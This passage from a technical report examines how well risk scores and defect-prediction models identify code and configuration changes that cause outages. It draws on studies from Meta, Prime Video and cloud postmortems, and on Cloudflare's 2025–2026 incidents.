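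Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Just-in-Time Defect Prediction*, questioned how much this had achieved. They built LApredict, a deliberately simple logistic regression whose only input is the number of lines a commit adds. It outperformed the existing approaches, including those using deep learning, according to *Bridging Expert Knowledge with Deep Learning Techniques for Just-In-Time Defect Prediction* (2024). LApredict is still a standard baseline, and *One Strategy Does Not Fit All* (2026) includes it among six models for predicting which commits introduce security flaws.

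Some of the deep models' earlier advantage came from how researchers had tested them. CC2Vec trained on the whole dataset, including the test commits but not their labels. *JITLine* repeated the experiment without the test commits in the training data. CC2Vec's F-measure, which combines precision and recall, fell by 38.5% on OpenStack, a cloud-computing project, and by 45.7% on Qt, a toolkit for building applications.

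Deep models can also be badly calibrated. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the commits it gives an 80% chance of being defective really are defective. Poor calibration matters little for ranking commits, but an exaggerated probability inflates any expected loss calculated from it.

*On the calibration of Just-in-time Defect Prediction* (Shahini, Bartel and Pohl, 2025) measured the average gap between predicted and actual defect rates for three models.

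| Model | Input | Average gap on OpenStack | Average gap on Qt |
|---|---|---|---|
| LApredict | Lines added | 9 points | 3 points |
| CodeBERT4JIT, a pre-trained language model | Commit message and code | 12 points | 8 points |
| DeepJIT | Commit message and code | 35 points | 33 points |

Only 8% of the commits in the Qt data are defective, so most of a 33-point gap must be overestimation. Shahini and colleagues found that Platt scaling, a standard correction that refits the probabilities on a separate set of commits, greatly reduced the largest gaps but made little difference to LApredict. Kamei and colleagues' model would also need a correction, because they deleted clean changes from the training data until half of the remaining changes were defective. This helps a model learn from rare cases but makes its raw probabilities too high.

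### Do language models understand the change?

Nam and colleagues tested whether newer models could judge an edit by its meaning. They first labelled commits using reverts instead of SZZ. They labelled a commit defective if a developer later undid it in a commit that named it and explained that it had broken something. In a check of 100 such labels, 92 were correct. The dataset has 13,432 changes from 22 projects, and 24% of the changes are defective.

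Of four language models trained on the dataset, CodeBERT had the best average result, with a precision of 31% and a recall of 56%. That precision is only slightly better than the 24% that picking changes at random would give. The test is harder than most, though, because the models did not see commit messages and could not use diffusion (how widely a change is spread across the code), since every change in the dataset stays within one function in one file.

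Nam and colleagues then altered the inputs so that the meaning of each edit was lost or reversed. For example, one typical fix adds a check that a value exists before the program uses it. Swapping the added and deleted lines turns this into an edit that removes the check and brings the bug back. A model that used the meaning of each edit should have done much worse on the altered data, but performance hardly changed. The models seem to have relied on which words appeared near the edit rather than on what the edit did.

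The four models had between 125 million and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) and are far weaker than the models that coding agents run on in late 2026. Claude Code's record at tracing bugs suggests that a stronger model can follow what an edit does. But Claude Code was given the finished fix, while a model predicting defects has to spot the problem before anyone has reported one.

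*Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), by engineers at Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, describes a system in which a language model reads the diff and fills in a set of structured measurements, and a small conventional classifier uses them to make the prediction. The language model can handle many programming languages, and people can still inspect the measurements behind each score.

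### All defects count the same

All of these models predict whether a commit contains a bug, so a misspelt menu item counts the same as an error that corrupts payment records. Kamei and colleagues gave every defect the same weight because they considered the severity ratings in bug databases unreliable, since a reporter may rate two equally serious bugs differently. Their ranking by risk per line could use expected harm instead of the yes-or-no label, but that would require the severity data they did not trust.

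The diffusion features measure how widely an edit is spread through the code, which has no fixed relation to reach, or how widely a failure would spread among users. The feature flag from the earlier example adds one line to one file, has an entropy of 0 and fixes no bug. Kamei and colleagues found that the defective changes their model missed were mostly changes that touched few files or did not fix bugs. The flag fits both descriptions, so almost any of these models would rank it below the 400-line refactor, which is less dangerous.

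A defect prediction needs careful interpretation even as an estimate of the probability of failure, because many bugs never cause a failure that users notice. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes how Meta's engineers dealt with this by changing the training label to whether a diff had caused a severe fault for users.

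## How well do risk scores find the changes that cause outages?

Meta's Diff Risk Score grew out of code freezes, periods when engineers are not allowed to land changes. Meta froze code when an outage would hurt the most users, such as during Black Friday sales, and when few engineers were working to fix one. Freezes prevent incidents, but they also delay many harmless changes. Meta gradually replaced them with more selective gates, and its papers on those gates report how well a score can identify the changes that cause outages.

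### From frozen code to scored diffs

*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's early code freezes as "red zones" in which nobody could land a diff without an exception. Engineers objected that many changes, such as edits to internal tools, could not cause an outage for users. Meta then had managers name an expert for each area of the codebase, and the experts listed the file paths where they thought changes were most dangerous. A diff that touched a listed path had to wait or needed a written reason and sometimes the expert's approval.

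The lists were imprecise. Mockus and colleagues replayed them on past changes and found that the lists would have stopped 27.3% of diffs and caught 38% of the incidents. Stopping the same number of diffs at random would have caught about 27.3%, so the lists did only 1.4 times as well as chance. The codebase was too large for anyone to rate every file, so the experts listed whole folders, including the harmless files in them. The lists also did not account for the edit itself, so they stopped diffs that only changed a comment. Abreu and colleagues add that the lists recorded perceived risk and needed constant updating by hand. Meta also had no easy way to loosen a list for an ordinary weekend or tighten it for a holiday.

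A statistical model solves that last problem by ranking all changes, which lets the company choose what share to stop. Meta's first model was a logistic regression that scored files on five inputs: whether an earlier incident-causing diff had modified the file, how often the file had changed, whether it belonged to a core service, how much of it the tests covered, and how long it was. Each diff received the score of its riskiest file. If the gate had been set to stop 27.3% of diffs, the same share that the experts' lists stopped, this model would have caught 56% of incidents.

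A second model, which scored the whole diff using additional facts about the edit, its author and its reviewers, would have caught 60.8%. Most of the improvement over the experts therefore came from the files' records, above all from whether the files had been involved in an earlier incident. For gates that stopped fewer than 20% of diffs, the file model did at least as well as the diff model.

### What the regression uses

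Abreu and colleagues describe a regression that had been in production for more than nine months. Meta's engineers computed almost 100 possible predictors for it and kept about a dozen.

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| Size of the change | Lines added and deleted, relative to the file's length; whether the diff creates new files; whether it does nothing else |
| Diffusion | Number of files; number of people who have edited them |
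| Criticality | Earlier incidents in the same file; earlier incidents in the same folder; whether a file belongs to a high-criticality service |
| Files | Total logical complexity; programming language |
| Expertise | Whether the author created the file; how many diffs the author has landed |

Much of this resembles the general commit features that Kamei and colleagues used. The main addition is the criticality group. Its service rating is the closest thing in the score to a measure of reach, but the model uses the rating only to predict whether an incident will happen.

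The labels are also better than those in most defect research. Meta reviews every incident and records what triggered it, so its models are trained on causes identified by experts rather than inferred by the SZZ heuristic.

In the diff model that Mockus and colleagues tested, more reviewers and higher test coverage both raised the predicted risk, which seems backwards. This is probably because engineers already give extra reviewers and tests to code they know is dangerous, but some faults still get through. The model's inputs include the extra care but not the danger that prompted it. Meta could not deploy a score that seemed to encourage developers to test less, so the team looked for other predictors that worked about as well and made more sense. A feature can predict incidents without causing them, so changing it may lower any such score without reducing the risk.

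### Training language models on past incidents

A regression on these features doesn't account for what a diff does to the code, so Abreu and colleagues also tried language models. They gave each model a diff's title, test plan (the commands its author ran to check the change) and changed lines.

The best of them, iDiffLlama-13B, is based on Code Llama, a publicly available model for code. Meta first trained it further on the company's own code and past diffs so that it would learn how code there tends to change. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict a diff's label, which was 1 if the diff had caused an incident and 0 if it had not. They used the probability that the model assigned to "1" as the score, because a 0 or 1 alone can't rank diffs.

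The training data had only 1,981 incidents in 855,282 diffs, so the researchers resampled it to get five harmless diffs for each harmful one. They did not resample the test data, which had 305 incidents in 181,052 diffs. The test diffs were from July to October 2023, later than all the training data.

The three gates in the table correspond to Meta's settings for weekends and for periods of medium and high impact on users.

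| Diffs stopped | Incidents caught by the regression | Incidents caught by iDiffLlama-13B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26.2% | 1.40 |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42.3% | 1.52 |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 88.5% | 1.05 |

At the 10% gate, the language model caught about 129 of the 305 incidents and the regression caught about 85. At the 50% gate, the difference was only about 12 incidents.

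The model needed fine-tuning to beat the regression. Feeding its internal representation of each diff to a separate small classifier instead gave worse results than the regression at every gate. Training on diffs also seems to have mattered more than size. A model with 34 billion parameters that had seen Meta's code but not its diffs caught 35.7% at the 10% gate, while iDiffLlama-13B, with 13 billion, caught 42.3%. In a second part of the company, with 160 incidents, iDiffLlama-13B caught 39.4% at the same gate, compared with 26.3% for the regression already in use there.

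These results are dated because they describe changes made in 2023 and models built on Code Llama, which is far weaker than current models. They also come from replaying old data, where "caught" means that the gate would have stopped the diff. In practice, the author might wait until Monday and land the same faulty diff. Mockus and colleagues say that weekend freezes mainly delay incidents until more engineers are available.

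### What the score says about a single diff

A company can use the same ranking to clear changes or to stop them. Suppose it clears the safest half, the cut-off that Meta later adopted for some agent-written diffs. The regression's 50% gate catches 84.6% of incidents, so the other half of the diffs still causes 15.4%. The risk per diff in that half, relative to the average diff, is

15.4% ÷ 50% = 0.31

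A diff in the safest half is therefore about a third as likely to cause an incident as an average one. That reduction is useful, but in Meta's test data it still leaves about 47 incidents among 90,500 diffs, or one in 1,900. With the language model's ranking, the risk falls to 0.23 times the average.

The result depends heavily on the cut-off. If a company clears every diff outside the riskiest 10%, the cleared diffs still cause 72.1% of incidents, and their average risk is 0.80 times the overall average. Adams and colleagues report that Meta by default clears only the safest 5% of human-written diffs, but they don't report what share of incidents those diffs cause.

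The opposite calculation starts with a diff that the gate has stopped. Assume that 1 in 10,000 diffs causes an incident. By the precision formula from the first section, the share of stopped diffs that would cause one is

27.9% × 0.0001 ÷ 10% = 0.000279

or one in about 3,600. Meta's measured base rate was much higher, at 1 in 594, and the second row of the table uses it.

| Share of all diffs that cause an incident | Stopped diffs that would cause one: regression, 10% gate | Stopped diffs that would cause one: iDiffLlama-13B, 10% gate |
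|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 1 in 3,600 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 in 594 (measured at Meta) | 1 in 213 | 1 in 140 |

Even in the most favourable cell, more than 99% of the diffs the gate stops are harmless. A high score can still justify a second reviewer or a slower rollout, since those add little work per diff. But engineers who see 139 false alarms for each real one have good reason to doubt the next warning.

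### What Meta has reported since

Adams and colleagues (2026) illustrate a goal with a gate that catches 60% of incidents by flagging 10% of diffs, but their paper reports no test that produced the figure. The highest measured figure for a 10% gate in Meta's papers discussed here is still the 42.3% from 2024. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (Liu, Jabre and colleagues, July 2026), also from Meta, cites that result as "over 40%". Mockus and colleagues measured 60.8%, but for a gate that stops almost three times as many diffs.

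The score has kept changing. Meta's *The state of the research* (2025) lists 19 uses for risk tooling and says that the score runs on a fine-tuned Llama model. Liu and colleagues used a version with 70 billion parameters. The newer versions may well catch more than 42.3%, but readers would need a published test to confirm that.

Results from live use are encouraging but harder to interpret. Over three days of record traffic in July 2023, the file model stopped 26% of diffs. Developers landed about a third of those anyway by choosing an approved reason, and Meta had no major incidents. During the winter 2023 freeze, the diff model stopped only 16% of diffs. Mockus and colleagues report that 42% more diffs landed than in the previous winter and that incidents fell by 52%.

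By those two figures, incidents per landed diff fell by about two-thirds. The gate probably didn't cause all of that drop. In the replay, a gate that stopped 27.3% of diffs caught 60.8% of incidents, so one that stopped 16% of diffs and then let a third of those through should have caught considerably fewer. The rest of the drop could be due to other reliability work, chance, or authors taking more care after a warning.

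*The state of the research* reports that Meta engineers landed more than 10,000 changes during a major partner event in 2024 with "minimal production impact". Previously, a freeze would have blocked these changes. If they were as risky as the safest half in the 2023 test, they would have caused about five incidents, compared with 17 for the same number of average changes. Meta doesn't say how many incidents they actually caused.

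*Code Reviewer Recommendation for High Risk Diffs at Scale*, by Paraspatki, Reznicek and colleagues, describes the most careful experiment on what happens after a warning. One part of the study took the riskiest 5% of diffs over five weeks and randomly assigned 15,794 of them to two groups. One group had the usual review. In the other, the system added a recommended reviewer and warned authors who tried to land a diff without approval from that person or another highly recommended reviewer. Authors could dismiss the warning by giving a reason.

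The extra step increased comments by 6% and made authors 13% more likely to abandon the diff. The share of diffs whose final version scored below the high-risk threshold rose by almost 10%. Processing time rose by less than half a percent.

But Paraspatki and colleagues did not measure incidents. If the riskiest 5% of diffs caused incidents at the rate in the 2023 test, each group would have had about 70 incidents, enough to detect a large effect but not a small one. A lower score is weak evidence of a safer diff, because the warning tells the diff's author what raises the score. A screenshot in Liu and colleagues' paper shows the tool recommending a longer test plan and smaller changes. An author who splits a large diff into three may get three lower scores for the same code.

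The trial does concern blast radius in one respect, because a change's author could also clear the warning by adding a safe way to roll it back, such as a switch that turns off the new code. This doesn't make a fault less likely, but it can shorten the outage.

### Finding the risky lines

A warning on a large diff is of little use if the reviewer doesn't know where to look. Liu and colleagues tried to identify the parts to check from the language model's attention weights, which control how much each piece of the input contributes at a given step as the model computes its score. The researchers averaged these weights and combined them into scores for lines, files and hunks, which are the blocks of neighbouring changes that a review tool displays together. They then highlighted the highest-scoring parts for the reviewer.

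The highlights were tested against lines that engineers had marked as the cause of past outages. The author of each diff usually chose the lines, and three other engineers checked the choice.

| Highlighted part | Diffs where it included a line that caused the outage | Share of the diff to read |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 lines | 31% | 8% |
| Top 30 lines | 54% | 23% |
| Top hunk | 31% | 15% |
| Top 2 hunks | 54% | 26% |
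| Top 3 files | 92% | 79% |

Liu and colleagues prefer highlighting the top two hunks to highlighting scattered lines, which make little sense without the code around them. In slightly more than half of the diffs, a reviewer who read only those hunks, about a quarter of the changed lines, would have seen at least one line relevant to the outage. They don't compare this with choosing hunks at random. If each outage came from a single hunk of typical size, random choice would succeed roughly a quarter of the time, so the highlights probably help, though they miss the cause in nearly half of the diffs.

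The test set also appears to be very small. The paper doesn't give its size, but nearly all the percentages fit a total of 26 diffs, so 54% would be 14 diffs. Every diff in the test set had caused an outage. In daily use, well over 99% of flagged diffs may be harmless, and the tool will highlight two hunks in each of those too.

Engineers' early reactions suggest that this is a problem. Of 55 responses to the feature, 48 were negative, though annoyed people may be more likely to respond. They complained that it highlighted test files, automatically generated code and routine patterns. The model may also attend to a line because it makes the change look safe rather than risky, and the highlighting doesn't distinguish between the two.

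### Prime Video's test

Prime Video has a similar problem with the freezes it imposes during live sport. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features*, published in July 2026, tests whether the diff alone can identify risky changes, without information about the author or the project's history. Such a model could work on a new codebase, where Meta's strongest predictor, earlier incidents in the same file, would be unavailable.

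The researchers used the company's incident reports to identify 149 commits that had caused incidents. They added 2,831 safe commits and computed 28 features for each commit. Claude Sonnet 3.7 extracted most of the features, such as the depth of nested code, and conventional tools counted violations of coding style. The researchers then used XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, to predict which commits would cause incidents. They ran the same procedure on a public dataset of bugs from Apache projects.

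| Dataset | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime Video | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Apache | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Average | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The first row is more relevant here than the headline averages for recall and F1 (the F-measure), because those averages mix production incidents with ordinary bugs.

The researchers kept one risky commit for every 19 safe ones in the test data because they estimated that about 5% of Prime Video's production commits lead to an incident report. This ratio is sounder than an even split, which would have raised the precision above 99%. But 5% is about 30 times Meta's base rate, probably in part because the two companies count different things as incidents.

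On the Prime Video data, the model flagged about 117 of the 149 risky commits and about 9 of the 2,831 safe ones (0.33%). The next table applies those error rates to 100,000 changes at three base rates.

| Base rate | Harmful changes caught | Harmless changes flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (Prime Video) | 3,940 | 315 | 93% |
| 1 in 594 (Meta) | 133 | 331 | 29% |
| 1 in 10,000 (assumed) | 8 | 331 | 2% |

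A precision of 29% at Meta's base rate would still be far higher than that of the Diff Risk Score's 10% gate, which is below 1%. The way the system was tested probably explains some of the gap. The false-alarm rate is based on about nine wrongly flagged commits, and nine more would cut the precision from 29% to 17%. Like Kamei and colleagues, the researchers also divided the commits into training and test sets without regard to date. Two commits to the same file will have similar values for features such as the file's length and number of functions, so the model's predictions may depend on which file was changed rather than on how risky the change was. The system was not yet in use, and the researchers' next step was to run it silently during live events and compare its predictions with what happened.

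The researchers also tested which features mattered by removing groups of them and retraining the model. F1 stayed at 0.85 without the measures of change size, such as lines added and deleted, but fell to 0.57 with only those measures. Measures of the code's structure, including nesting and the number of possible paths through it, reached 0.81 alone. The researchers conclude that the amount of change is a noisy predictor and that structural complexity is a much stronger one.

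The Prime Video result doesn't necessarily conflict with that of LApredict, the model that did well using only the number of lines added, because the two were predicting different things. The Prime Video comparison also doesn't isolate complexity, since its "structural" group includes the length of the code. Mockus and colleagues found that length and complexity were almost interchangeable at Meta, with a correlation of 0.96 across files. A safer reading is that the kind of code being edited predicted incidents better than the size of the edit.

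The same study tested language models on classifying the commits directly. Given six labelled examples, Claude Sonnet 4.5 caught 78% of the risky commits, nearly as many as XGBoost, but only 16% of the commits it flagged were risky, compared with 14% for Sonnet 3.7. Both models date from 2025 and neither had been trained on Prime Video's incidents, so these results are weak evidence of how well a current model could do with fine-tuning like Meta's.

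Other companies can now try that approach with *DRS-OSS* (2025), an open-source risk scorer that combines the commit message, the code and conventional change measures. It runs on a single graphics processor with 20 GB of memory, and a team can retrain it on its own repository. Meta's record of which diff triggered each incident is harder to copy.

These results are mainly about code. Prime Video's commits were in three programming languages, and the reviewer trial left out configuration diffs. According to *The state of the research*, code changes cause more of Meta's incidents than any other category, but configuration changes are "another large category". Meta has begun to build separate models for configuration changes, but in August 2025 these were at an earlier stage than the Diff Risk Score.

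## What do outage postmortems say about configuration changes?

Most risk scores leave out configuration, so the main public evidence about it comes from postmortems, which engineers write after an outage to explain what happened and what they will fix. Three studies have sorted postmortems or similar reports by cause. Google's *Results of Postmortem Analysis* covers the company's own outages. *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?* (Gunawi, Hao and colleagues, 2016) covers outages at well-known internet services, using reports found by searching the web. *Cloud Uptime Archive* (Talluri, Niewenhuis and colleagues, 2025) covers failures that Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud reported.

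| | Google | Gunawi and colleagues | Talluri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages | A sample of thousands | 597 at 32 services | About 267 |
| Period | 2010–2017 | 2009–2015 | 2020 |
| Material | Internal postmortems | News stories and public postmortems | Providers' public reports |
| Who assigned the cause | Google staff, using a standard template | Researchers, at least four per outage | Researchers, by hand |
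| Outages with no stated cause | Not given | 59% | 46% |
| Configuration | 31% of triggers | 10% of named causes | Most common cause |

Configuration changes were the second most common trigger of outages at Google, after releases of new software ("binary pushes"), which triggered 37%. Changes in user behaviour came third at 9%, and hardware accounted for 2%.

Configuration ranked lower in the older public reports, at 10% of causes, behind upgrades (16%), network failures (15%) and bugs (15%). Part of the gap arises because Gunawi and colleagues could count several causes for one outage, so the 10% is configuration's share of all the causes named. Configuration contributed to 34 of the 242 outages with a known cause, or 14%. It appeared together with a bug in 13 outages and with an unexpected load in 12. Some of these failures came from settings that had to agree but didn't. One service added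 servers and network capacity, but nobody raised the load limit in the network's "safety valve" to match.

Talluri and colleagues found that configuration errors were by far the most common cause of outages that hit several regions, the separate areas into which a cloud provider groups its data centres. In single-region outages, other causes such as overload and failing machines were also prominent. This makes sense, because a setting can apply everywhere, while a broken machine is in one place. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that a routine configuration change to Meta's backbone network made all of the company's services unreachable for six hours in October 2021. Talluri and colleagues' comparison covers only about 136 outages, which remained after they removed reports without a cause or other necessary details. They also left out AWS, the largest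 cloud provider, which had stated a cause for only 2.1% of its events.

Newer counts are scarce. KL and colleagues write that configuration and deployment changes are the largest category of outage triggers across cloud providers, but they take this from industry reports and don't count the two separately. Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk (2026) of the Uptime Institute rank power failures first in *Annual outage analysis 2026*. The institute surveys people who run data centres, whose work involves power more than software releases. Respondents most often blamed failures of configuration and change management for outages that began in the network.

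### Triggers and root causes

Google records both the trigger of an outage, which is the event that starts it, and the root cause, which is the underlying weakness that lets the event do harm. Configuration pushes triggered almost a third of the outages, but configuration is not among the five most common root causes, which are software (41%), failures in the development process (20%), complex system behaviour (17%), deployment planning (7%) and network failure (3%). Many of those pushes probably exposed a weakness somewhere else.

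During an upgrade at Azure in 2014, an operator mistakenly turned on a setting for one type of storage server when the team had tested it only on another type. The setting exposed a bug in the servers' software and caused an outage. Gunawi and colleagues recorded four causes for this outage: upgrade, configuration, human error and bug. Under Google's template, the trigger would probably have been a configuration push and the root cause software. Percentages from the two studies therefore can't be compared directly.

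For a gate, the trigger matters more than the faulty code, which may have been running for years, because the gate can still stop only the change waiting for approval. Engineers making repairs after an incident can change whatever will help most. *Characterizing Post-Incident Software Evolution* (2026) found that at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, a disproportionate share of the changes made after incidents were in repositories that hold mostly configuration. This doesn't show that configuration caused the incidents, since a new setting can also protect a system against a fault in its code.

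### The missing denominator

Engineers write a postmortem when a change fails but rarely when one succeeds, so the studies don't include the total number of changes. Their percentages therefore don't measure the risk that a configuration change will fail.

The table below uses invented numbers for a company with 37 outages triggered by software releases and 31 by configuration changes, the same proportions as at Google. The company makes 37,000 software releases, and the last three rows show different possible numbers of configuration changes.

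| | Changes made | Outages triggered | Risk per change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software releases | 37,000 | 37 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Configuration, if changes are rare | 3,100 | 31 | 1 in 100 |
| Configuration, if changes are fairly common | 31,000 | 31 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Configuration, if changes are very common | 310,000 | 31 | 1 in 10,000 |

A configuration change could be ten times as risky as a software release, equally risky or a tenth as risky, and the postmortems would look the same in each case. In general,

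risk of a configuration change = risk of an average change × (configuration's share of outages ÷ configuration's share of changes)

where "outages" means those that a change triggered. Postmortems supply only configuration's share of outages. The UK financial regulator's review could calculate failure rates because it had data on the harmless changes too.

Even a company that counted its changes would have to define a single change. A software release may combine hundreds of diffs, while a configuration push may alter only one value. The risk per release can therefore be much higher than the risk per diff.

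Outages may be more frequent when engineers make more changes, though the evidence is indirect. Talluri and colleagues found that web and cloud services failed more often on weekdays than at weekends, and suggest that this is because companies avoid releasing new versions close to the weekend. A type of change could therefore be the most common cause of outages simply because engineers make it so often.

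The percentages can still be used to estimate how many outages a gate could catch. At Google, a gate that examined only software releases could have caught at most 37% of outages. If it had caught 42.3% of those, the share Meta's language model caught by stopping the riskiest 10% of diffs, it would have caught about 16% of all outages. Examining configuration changes as well would have raised the maximum to 68%.

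### Which outages get a public explanation

Public reports are also a selective sample. Donnellan and colleagues rate the accuracy of these reports as "Poor" and no longer collect reports of the smallest outages, whose details are hard to verify. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) assembled public incident reports for testing language models. They considered nine providers but dropped three because most of their reports lacked enough explanation, and AWS because it had published only 17 reports, though thorough ones. From the remaining five, they removed reports with neither a usable cause nor a fix, many of which contained little more than a notice that the problem was over.

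The final collection has 950 reports, and 45% come from one company, Atlassian. Tran and colleagues don't break the reports down by cause, but any breakdown would largely reflect Atlassian's outages.

A company that explains its failures can seem more prone to them than one that stays quiet. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) calls Cloudflare's public incident reports the most detailed in the industry. Cloudflare even published one about a faulty routing policy that affected a single router in Miami. Its reports are therefore useful for studying how configuration changes fail, but they are poor evidence of how often such changes fail at other companies.

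### Two changes on 5 December 2025

The switch-off at Cloudflare described earlier was the second of two changes that engineers made that day to protect customers from a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. The company's firewall holds part of each web request in memory while it checks for attacks. For the first change, the engineers began raising the limit on that part from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte, using Cloudflare's gradual deployment system.

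During the rollout, the engineers noticed that the internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size, so they turned the tool off through the global configuration system, which doesn't apply changes gradually.

They turned the tool off with a kill switch, which disables a firewall rule quickly. They followed the standard procedure and had used the switch several times before, but never on a rule whose action was "execute", which runs another set of rules. The software correctly skipped the other set, then tried to read its results, which did not exist. Almost every request failed for sites that used both a standard set of firewall rules and the older version of Cloudflare's proxy, the software that handles web traffic.

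Losing about 28% of traffic for 25 minutes is equivalent to losing all traffic for 7 minutes (0.28 × 25), in the units used earlier for expected loss. If the switch-off had gone to only a representative 1% of servers, the same fault would have caused a loss of 0.07 minutes, even if it had taken just as long to fix. The global system spread the change too quickly for anyone to stop it at that point. The change had reached the whole network by 08:48, two minutes before the company declared an incident.

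The next table compares what three checks could have shown before each change went out. The first two rows are partly guesswork, because Cloudflare doesn't report a risk label or a line count for either change.

| | Raising the memory limit | Turning off the test tool |
|---|---|---|
| Planning label | Probably needs care, because it affects how the firewall handles customer traffic | Probably routine, because the tool is internal and the procedure is standard |
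| Line count | Possibly small | Probably a single setting |
| Delivery route | Gradual | Every server within seconds |

Ranking the two changes by planning label would probably have put them in the wrong order. Line count might not have separated them, since raising a limit can also be a very small edit. Only the delivery route would have shown that the switch-off could do more damage.

Nobody could have predicted from the route that the switch-off would fail. The route indicates how far a change will spread, and it was the same for every change sent through that system. Cloudflare also uses the system for its customers' settings, so that a new web address or security rule reaches 90% of its servers within seconds. A gate that stopped every change on this route would have had very low precision. It is better to send ordinary changes by a slower route and keep the fast one for emergencies.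 Cloudflare concluded that near-instant updates are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary".

There was also a clue about the probability of failure, since nobody had ever used the kill switch on this type of rule. A program could have found this by checking a log of past uses. As at Rogers and Optus, earlier successes were reassuring, but the new change differed from them in a way that mattered. This clue is much easier to spot in hindsight, because the type of rule was only one of many ways in which this use of the kill switch differed from earlier ones, and most such differences are harmless.

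### A staged change with a global effect

Cloudflare's larger outage, on 18 November 2025, would have been harder to catch by checking the delivery route. Prince (2025), in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025*, traces it to a database permissions change that the company was rolling out gradually.

The database ran a query every five minutes to build a file listing the features, or traits of web requests, that Cloudflare's bot-detection model uses to tell bots from people. The new permissions gave the query access to a second copy of the same information, so it began to return duplicates, and the file more than doubled in length. Each new file then went to every machine in the network. The proxy normally loaded about 60 features and had a limit of 200. The faulty file exceeded that limit, and the newer version of the proxy crashed.

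The gradual rollout made the problem harder to diagnose. At first only part of the database had the new permissions, so the query sometimes produced a good file and sometimes a bad one. The network failed, recovered and failed again, which led engineers to suspect an attack. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, three hours after customers saw the first errors.

A check of the delivery route would have shown that the permission change was going out in stages, and might have rated it as safe. To find the danger, the check would have had to trace the change in advance from the database to the query, then to the file and the machines that loaded it. The alternative is to treat each new version of the file as a separate change. The file had always been the same size and suddenly more than doubled, so a simple size check would probably have worked, even though size was of little use in December.

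This outage also shows how much a count of causes can depend on the wording of reports. Prince blamed the database permissions. A month later, Cloudflare's recovery plan described the change as an automatic update to the bot classifier, and in 2026 Cloudflare called it a "failed rollout" of that classifier. A researcher could reasonably file the outage under database changes, configuration or software releases.

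Tuber and Trumic (2026), in *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026*, attribute a third outage to a change in how the company manages internet addresses that customers bring with them. The change accidentally withdrew some customers' routes to the internet. Surfing Complexity points out that this change came from work meant to improve reliability. The November change was also supposed to make the database more secure and reliable, and the December change was part of a security fix. A label such as "reliability improvement" is therefore not a good reason to skip a check. These three cases can't show that such work is especially dangerous, though, because the many improvements that caused no trouble have no postmortems.

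### Staged rollout for configuration

Other companies had already drawn the same lesson from smaller failures. In April 2022, a configuration change intended to improve Gmail's performance delayed messages for just over an hour. In its report, which Tran and colleagues reproduce, Google's planned remedies included releasing future changes in stages instead of globally.

Cloudflare's move to gradual configuration rollout relies on a system called Snapstone, which bundles each change into a package and releases it in stages. A package can contain a data file like the one in November or a control flag like the one in December. Before Snapstone, teams could stage configuration changes, but it took a lot of work and they did not do it consistently.

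According to Cloudflare, Snapstone would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic. That seems plausible, because the fault produced obvious errors as soon as a machine loaded the file. But Cloudflare doesn't report how many incidents it had before and after it introduced Snapstone. The system also protects only the types of configuration that teams have put into it, and teams could easily overlook a file that a database rebuilds every five minutes.

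Cloudflare therefore made its software more tolerant of bad configuration as well. If a program can't read a new file, it keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, it either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on what Cloudflare chose for that product. This makes a failure less severe even when the faulty file reaches every machine.

The company has also written coding rules that AI reviewers enforce, including a ban on the shortcut that made the proxy crash in November. It says that if the rules had been enforced earlier, the code behind both 2025 outages would have been rejected. This is partly hindsight, since some of the rules prohibit mistakes that the company learned about from outages.

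Meta has better figures on staged rollout. Every code and configuration change there has to pass health checks during rollout. The checks, described by KL and colleagues, compare machines that have the change with similar machines that don't. Over one year, Meta reduced the checks' false-positive rate from 12.1% to 2.7%, and two senior engineers who reviewed 500 random failures found the figure about right. If the rate means the share of failed checks that were false alarms, as that review suggests, about 97% of failed checks pointed to a real problem. Of the diffs stopped by the 10% gate on Meta's risk score, fewer than 1% had a real problem.

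Health checks can be this precise because they detect a failure that has already begun, whereas a risk score has to predict one. But some users may experience the failure before the checks detect it. The checks can also miss problems that take hours to develop, because a rollout can't wait indefinitely. The smallest canaries may have too little traffic for a meaningful comparison.

A health check also has to cover the right service. Meta's system uses past data to find other services closely linked to the one being changed, and runs their checks too. In November 2025, Cloudflare's database kept answering queries while the proxy crashed, so a check on the database alone could easily have passed.

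## How much of a change's reach can be computed in advance?

Some tools analyze a change before it begins to spread and calculate what it could affect, whereas health checks detect damage afterward.

| Method | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Change impact analysis | Source code, or a map of which services call each other | Everything that depends on the edited part |
| Infrastructure dry run | A description of the infrastructure and a record of what exists | Objects the change would create, alter or delete |
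| Configuration check | Proposed values and the program that will read them | Errors the values would cause |
| Network verification | The settings of every router | Where traffic would go |
| Permission analysis | The credentials available to an agent | Everything the agent could alter |

### Following the dependencies

Within one program, change impact analysis starts from a call graph, which records the callers of every function. An analysis tool finds the functions that a diff edits, then adds their callers, the callers of those, and so on until it finds no new ones. The result is the set of functions whose behaviour the diff could alter. The same procedure works on whole services, using a map of which service calls which. Companies often build that map from logs of real requests.

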